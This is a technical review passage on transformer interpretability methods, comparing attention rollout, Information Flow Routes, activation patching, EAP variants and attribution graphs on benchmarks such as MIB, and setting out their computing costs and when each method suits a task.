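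UNPACK takes the attention weights from a single run, as rollout does, but also credits the components that produced those weights. When credit reaches a head, the method divides it among the positions the head read from. It then splits each position's credit equally, with a third each going to the components that shaped the value, the key and the query. The equal split is a convention, much like rollout's even split between attention and the residual stream, although Chen and colleagues report stable results across the settings they tried.

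UNPACK was tested on 100 indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small. Tracing credit back from the name movers' queries found the inhibition heads every time, with a median rank of 1 among the heads found. Tracing it back from the name movers' keys found them only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. This agrees with the earlier path patching result that the inhibition heads act on the queries, and UNPACK needed no corrupted prompt. So a method can use fixed attention weights and still identify the components that determined them. However, the credit does not measure what would happen if those components changed.

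### Is rollout correlational and circuit analysis causal?

Rollout multiplies the attention weights that the model used on one input. It doesn't measure a correlation, so it is wrong to call it correlational in contrast to causal circuit methods. Its scores would be the exact causal effect of each token if every head copied its share of what it read and there were no MLPs, but real transformers don't meet these conditions. Biccari and colleagues call rollout a surrogate for how attention spreads information, and they reject reading its scores as causal effects.

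*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes the edges of an attribution graph as direct linear causal relationships between features, but notes that dozens of attention components can modulate a single edge. This description is accurate for the local replacement model, where each edge gives the exact effect of one feature on another's input. That model is much closer to the original than rollout's is, because it includes the OV matrices and an approximation of the MLPs. But like rollout's model, it still differs from the original, and Ameisen and colleagues treat its graphs as hypotheses to test on the original.

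Some of those tests are almost certain to succeed. If a graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A with attention frozen will nearly always lower B's input, because the edge was calculated from the same fixed matrices. Ameisen and colleagues say that this confirmation comes "for free". Effects further along the graph are informative because the predictions about them could fail. For example, if the graph also shows that B activates C and that C raises a token's logit, C and the logit might not respond as predicted.

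The results also depend on the strength of the intervention. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" group at its normal strength had only a minor effect on the logit of "DAG", and the researchers saw a clear effect only when they multiplied the activations by −5. They think such strong interventions are necessary because their features capture the mechanism incompletely. Such an experiment can confirm the direction of an effect, but it provides little information about how much the group contributed in the normal run.

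Scores based on gradients also need checking because they can underestimate large effects. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head attends very confidently to one position, its softmax is saturated, so the gradient for the keys is small. Suppose a head chooses between "Sally" and one other position, with attention scores of 5 and 0, which gives "Sally" a weight of 0.993. If the whole score of 5 depends on "Aunt" coming just before "Sally", removing that information lowers the weight to 0.5, a fall of 0.49. The gradient of the weight with respect to the score is $0.993\times0.007\approx0.0066$, so the linear estimate is a fall of only $5\times0.0066\approx0.03$. A circuit method that relied on this estimate could miss why the head attended to "Sally".

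Even a score that correctly describes the model's calculation may differ from the effect of an intervention. Chen and colleagues found that components in layer 0 of GPT-2 small received a lot of credit on indirect object prompts. They compared these with similar prompts that had three different names and no repeats. On the new prompts, the components that path patching had identified in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often among the sources of credit, but those in layer 0 appeared about as often. Chen and colleagues compare the layer 0 components to a bias term, which adds the same amount whatever the input. They conclude that contribution "complements intervention rather than replacing it". The contrast prompts allowed them to tell the two groups of components apart, but they had no suitable ones for the "greater than" task.

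This doesn't mean that the model could do without layer 0, since comparing two prompts reveals only what differs between them.

The important distinction is between predicting an effect and measuring it. Rollout scores, gradient estimates and graph edges all predict what an intervention would do, but they differ in how much of the model they take into account. Token deletion and patching measure an effect on the original model. A circuit assembled from gradient estimates is no more causal than a rollout map until someone runs those interventions.

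A measured effect is evidence only about the property that the experiment tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues test a circuit for sufficiency by corrupting every edge outside it, and for necessity by corrupting the circuit itself. A circuit can pass the sufficiency test but fail the necessity test if a backup mechanism outside it can take over.

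## How do the two approaches compare on the same task, and what does each cost?

Rollout scores tokens and most circuit methods score components, so few experiments compare them directly. The closest comparison comes from *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024), which draws on both approaches. It takes the closeness measure from ALTI, a method developed to repair rollout, and uses it to extract a graph of components from a single forward pass.

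### A circuit from one forward pass

The graph has a node for the vector at each token position after every attention block and every MLP block. The edges into a node stand for whatever adds to its vector: the residual stream, the MLP, or a head reading from some position $j$, which adds $a_{ij}\,x_jW_{OV}$. If the vector at a node is the sum $y=z_1+\dots+z_m$, the importance of one edge is

$$\text{importance}(z_j,y)=\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k},\qquad p_j=\max\bigl(0,\;\|y\|_1-\|z_j-y\|_1\bigr).$$

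Suppose the residual stream brings $(2,1)$ to a position, one head brings $(3,0)$ from "Mary" and another brings $(-1,1)$ from "store". The sum is $(4,2)$, and the values of $p_j$ are 3, 3 and 0. The residual stream and the first head each get an importance of 0.5, and the second head gets none.

The search starts at the final position's vector after the last layer. It keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, moves to the nodes those edges come from, and repeats this down to the embeddings. For GPT-2 small, Ferrando and Voita set $\tau$ to 0.03 or 0.04.

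ALTI and rollout multiply numbers along a path, but this search keeps or drops each edge based only on its share of the next vector. With $\tau=0.03$, it keeps a path of three edges with an importance of 0.05 each, although their product is about 0.0001. It also drops thirty heads that each supply 2% of a vector, although together they supply 60%. Like rollout, the search takes the attention weights as given. It produces the same graph whichever next word we ask about, because it starts from the final vector rather than a logit.

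On the indirect object prompts, Ferrando and Voita counted how often each head of GPT-2 small had at least one edge in the graph. The most frequent heads were largely those that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching, but several heads outside that circuit appeared in nearly every graph. These generic heads no longer stood out when Ferrando and Voita compared the frequencies with those on prompts that had three different names, but neither did the previous-token heads, which are part of Wang and colleagues' circuit.

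The generic heads are not necessarily errors. Some may make a name likely at that point in the sentence, and patching with a three-name prompt can't detect that effect.

The choice of contrast prompt also mattered on the "greater than" task, which uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The original patching study used prompts whose first year ended in "01" as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads that were important on ordinary prompts were also important on these. This makes sense because after 1701 the model still has to avoid "00". When the first year ended in "00", the heads that compare years became less important. Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on a template that someone has to choose.

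This somewhat overstates the problem, because their count measures whether a head contributes, while patching measures whether its contribution changes. A head that reads the first year can be equally active for 1701 and 1732 and still write something different for each, and the original study did find the circuit using "01".

The method took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 indirect object prompts, compared with the 8 minutes that Conmy and colleagues reported for ACDC. It also works without contrast prompts. On 1,000 ordinary sentences, it identified heads in Llama 2 7B that attend to the previous token and heads that merge the pieces of a word.

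In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared how models handle the past tense in English and Chinese. Chinese verbs don't change with tense, so the team could not write a pair of Chinese prompts that called for different verb forms. They used Information Flow Routes, which doesn't need such a pair, and found a head in Qwen2-0.5B that was frequently active in English but not in Chinese.

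They also found that the method tends to produce larger circuits with more generic components than path patching does. In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, head frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese indirect object prompts. The correlation was still 0.48 between English indirect object prompts and the unrelated English past-tense task, and generic heads probably explain much of that overlap.

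### Ranking the edges of a circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested Information Flow Routes alongside patching-based methods in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). The benchmark covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and measured each circuit's faithfulness while corrupting the activations on all edges outside it.

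Two areas summarise the resulting curve $f(k)$, where $k$ is the share of edges in the circuit:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is high when small circuits do the task well. It can exceed 1, because leaving out edges that work against the right answer can give a circuit a larger logit difference than the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits of every size match the full model's logit difference. If a method's circuits recover none of that difference until they contain half of the edges, and the recovered fraction then rises in a straight line to 1, the CPR is 0.25 and the CMD is 0.75, which is close to what random circuits score.

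The table shows the CMD on the public test prompts, where lower is better. Both EAP methods use corrupted prompts to score the edges, and EAP-IG also averages gradients between the original and corrupted prompts.

| Task and model | Random | Information Flow Routes | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
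| Indirect object, Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Colours, Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Science (easy), Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Science (easy), Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
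| Science (hard), Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Information Flow Routes averages 0.61, much closer to random circuits (0.72) than to EAP (0.08) or EAP-IG (0.07). It does worse than random in three of the eleven cases. On a second, private set of test prompts, its score on the hard science questions improved to 0.53, and the other ten scores changed by at most 0.06.

Part of the gap comes from the contrast prompts. MIB corrupts the edges outside a circuit with the same kind of prompt that EAP uses to score them. Information Flow Routes doesn't use these prompts, so much of a small circuit it selects can consist of generic edges that carry the same information in the original and corrupted runs. When EAP uses average activations instead of corrupted ones, its CMD for indirect objects in GPT-2 small worsens from 0.03 to 0.29, compared with 0.42 for Information Flow Routes.

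But this can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama the same version of EAP still scores 0.04, compared with 0.83 for Information Flow Routes. MIB measures the difference between two answers, and a method that starts from the final vector doesn't take into account which two are being compared. A component can supply a large part of that vector but affect both logits equally, which leaves the difference unchanged.

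Mueller and colleagues also had to adapt the method to MIB's graph of heads and MLPs. The importance scores of the edges into each component add up to 1, so they are not comparable between components. An edge that supplies 40% of the input to an irrelevant head scores higher than one that supplies 10% of the input to the logits. Mueller and colleagues therefore built the method's circuits by searching greedily down from the logits instead of taking the highest-scoring edges overall.

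A more favourable result comes from a small transformer trained to find indirect objects with a circuit specified in advance. The test measured how often each method scored an edge of that circuit above an edge outside it. Information Flow Routes did so 71% of the time, the same as EAP-IG and just below EAP (73%), where chance would be 50%. This is only one artificial model, but the result suggests that the scores contain information about which edges matter.

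None of these results measures rollout itself. Rollout averages the heads and has no term for the MLPs, so it can't rank components. Information Flow Routes accounts for more of the model but doesn't multiply attention matrices across layers, so its poor results don't show whether that multiplication gives good token scores.

Measuring every edge exactly can also produce a poor circuit. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5, real patching of each edge had a worse CMD (0.49) than EAP-IG (0.02). Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they could only run real patching on fewer examples, and because the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Fast estimates can fail too. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies how language models balance parentheses, could not get reasonably faithful circuits from methods such as EAP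 and used real patching instead.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. Three teams entered circuit methods, all of which relied on interventions or estimates of their effects. One team averaged the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask. This gave a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG alone.

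Another team recalculated the edge scores on resampled prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. This method's CMD was close to the best earlier results in most cases, but on the colour questions in Llama it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for EAP. The third team's method, like rollout, works with whole paths from the input to the output, but it intervenes on each path instead of multiplying attention weights. Its CMD was 0.02 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, so scoring whole paths does not yet work reliably across models.

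### Attention and patching in the same model

Attention weights and patching effects can be compared more directly within one trained model. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained two-layer transformers to predict whether the rank of an elliptic curve, an equation such as $y^2=x^3+ax+b$, is 0 or 1. The rank is the number of independent rational solutions of infinite order. The input is a list of 128 numbers that describe the curve. The number at a prime position $p$ depends on how many solutions the equation has modulo $p$, and the numbers at prime positions determine all the others.

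Attention correctly indicated that prime positions mattered, but it was a poor guide to which primes mattered. Across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to the rest. For one representative model, Konda took pairs of curves with different ranks and copied the vector at one position from the rank-0 run into the rank-1 run. The table gives the share of the logit difference that this restored, averaged over 200 pairs, and the attention weight from the summary token in one first-layer head.

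| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

This head attended most to a position that had little effect and almost not at all to the position with the largest effect. Three non-prime positions (9, 25 and 26) were also among the ten most influential, though they received negligible attention.

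Rollout combines all the heads and both layers, so it might rank position 31 higher than this one head does. But positions 11 and 13 received the most attention across all layers, so rollout would probably still rank position 11 near the top.

It is less clear that position 11 is unimportant. The neuron that best separates the two ranks weights the primes in almost exactly the same order as the known formula $\log p/p$ (rank correlation 0.997), which gives 11 about twice the weight of 31. With only 200 pairs and effects of 1 to 3%, some of the order in the patching results may be due to chance.

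*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) gives a more general reason not to treat patching as a perfect benchmark. Suppose patching two positions changes their activations by $u$ and $v$, and the logit changes by the product $uv$. Patching either position alone has no effect on the logit, but patching both does. For a family of cubic interactions, the paper calculates that patching one site at a time misses 30% of the family's dimensions with two sites and 71.4% with five when the connections are affine (linear plus a constant).

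Concentrated attention can suggest which heads to test by ablation or patching, but it can't replace those tests. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Two heads in its first layer had equally concentrated attention, with normalised entropies of about 0.22 (0 means that all attention goes to one place, and 1 means that it is even), but ablation had a large effect for only one of them. In each of two later layers, the head with the most concentrated attention also had the layer's largest patching effects.

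### A head that locates the source of an answer

Patching can also show which attention map is worth reading. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied how language models answer questions from a supplied text. They replaced the true answer in each text with a false one, for example by writing that the Space Needle is in New York. If the model answered "New York", it must have used the text and not its memory that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

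They then used path patching with a text about an unrelated place to find the heads responsible. In Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, about ten heads accounted for nearly all of the effect. When the model answered from memory instead, accounting for the effect took more than thirty heads. One head in the first circuit (head 30 of layer 18 in Vicuna) attended sharply to the answer in the text.

The AttnAttrib method uses only this head's attention weights. For each token of the answer, it finds the sentence where the head's attention weight is highest, then ranks these sentences by that weight. This needs no extra forward pass, because the model already computes the weights while writing the answer. On several question sets, AttnAttrib located the supporting text better than prompting the model for a quotation, searching for the most similar sentence, or using gradients. On longer answers,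 removing the sentences it ranked highest also changed the response's probability more than removing those chosen by other methods.

Rollout would average this head with all the other heads in its layer, most of which attend elsewhere. For this task, choosing the right head seems to matter more than combining layers, although Basu and colleagues did not include rollout in their comparison.

The head's attention shows where an answer is in the text, but not whether the model used it, because the head also attends strongly to that answer when the model answers from memory instead. When Basu and colleagues increased the attention to the answer in the text in several layers, the model switched to it on 92% of the questions it had answered from memory. Someone who wants to know whether the model relied on a sentence still has to remove the sentence and run the model again.

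### Computing time and memory

Rollout needs every layer's attention weights, which many programs no longer provide. Fused attention code such as FlashAttention computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full matrix. To get the weights, researchers have to switch to a slower implementation or recompute them from the queries and keys. Information Flow Routes also needs the attention weights. Patching only replaces component outputs, so it can run with fused code.

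Long inputs also take a lot of memory. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads. For 8,192 tokens, one attention matrix has 67 million entries, and storing all 1,024 matrices at two bytes per entry takes about 137 gigabytes. Rollout can avoid most of this by averaging each layer's heads and multiplying the result into a running product that takes only 134 megabytes. But the program then has to multiply whole matrices together, instead of multiplying a single row by each layer's matrix from the top layer down.

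The compute needed for patching depends on whether researchers measure the effects or estimate them. Measuring them with real patching takes at least one forward pass per edge. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week, so they have no results for real edge patching in Gemma or Llama. EAP-IG, which estimates the effects, takes a few forward and backward passes per pair of prompts, however many edges the model has. A method that learns which edges to remove ran out of memory on the larger models, even with one example at a time on an 80-gigabyte processor.

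Attribution graphs take the most computation to set up. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. One with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours, or 160 days, on a single H100. A trained transcoder can be used for any number of prompts.

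Each graph then takes further backward passes through the original model, and more active features require more passes. With about 100 active features per token, a 30-token prompt has about 3,000 in total. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes trace only the features that seem to influence the output most.

### Preparation, reading and tools

Contrast prompts take human effort instead of computing time. In the indirect object task, changing one name is enough, but contrasting images are harder to make because blacking out patches can disrupt the model. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) used images in which a segmentation model had cut out the object and another model had filled in a plausible background. They then searched for a separate circuit for each class of object. To make the search manageable, they treated all the heads in a layer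 as a single receiver, which reduced the number of candidate edges by a factor of roughly the number of heads per layer.

Attribution graphs take the longest to interpret. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and researchers have to label the features and group related ones by hand. A patching circuit is usually smaller, but researchers still have to work out what each head in it does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that software increasingly finds circuits automatically, but explaining them still largely requires people. It proposes a benchmark for testing whether AI agents can take over that work.

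Tools have removed some of this work for small open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the Circuit Tracer library has a web interface on Neuronpedia where anyone can generate an attribution graph for their own prompt, annotate it and share it. Researchers can also change feature values and observe the effect on the output. They still have to train their own transcoders for models that don't have public ones.

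### Choosing a method

For a quick look at an image classifier, rollout is often good enough when viewed beside a single-layer map for comparison. It can show that a model attends mostly to the background or to a label in the corner. For a model that generates text, AttnLRP or another method that accounts for the output is a better first choice. Information Flow Routes is an option for a first look at components when nobody can write a suitable contrast prompt, but its results on MIB are too weak to support conclusions without interventions.

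Auditing a single prediction usually means finding which part of the input it depended on, and an auditor can often measure this directly. For a decision based on a 40-sentence document, removing each sentence in turn takes 40 forward passes and no contrast prompts. The auditor should also remove some sentences together, in case the document repeats the evidence. For longer documents, AttnLRP or a head like the one Basu and colleagues found can narrow down which passages to remove. An attribution graph is worth the extra work when the question is about the model's intermediate steps, such as whether it calculated an answer or copied it from a hint.

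Patching is the better starting point for explaining a mechanism that operates across many prompts. Researchers can use EAP-IG to select candidate edges, patch those edges in the original model, and repeat the search with differently worded prompts. To learn what information the heads pass on, they can then trace a few representative prompts with attribution graphs, adding QK attributions if the mechanism includes how heads choose what to attend to. Rollout adds little here because it averages over the heads that the explanation has to distinguish.
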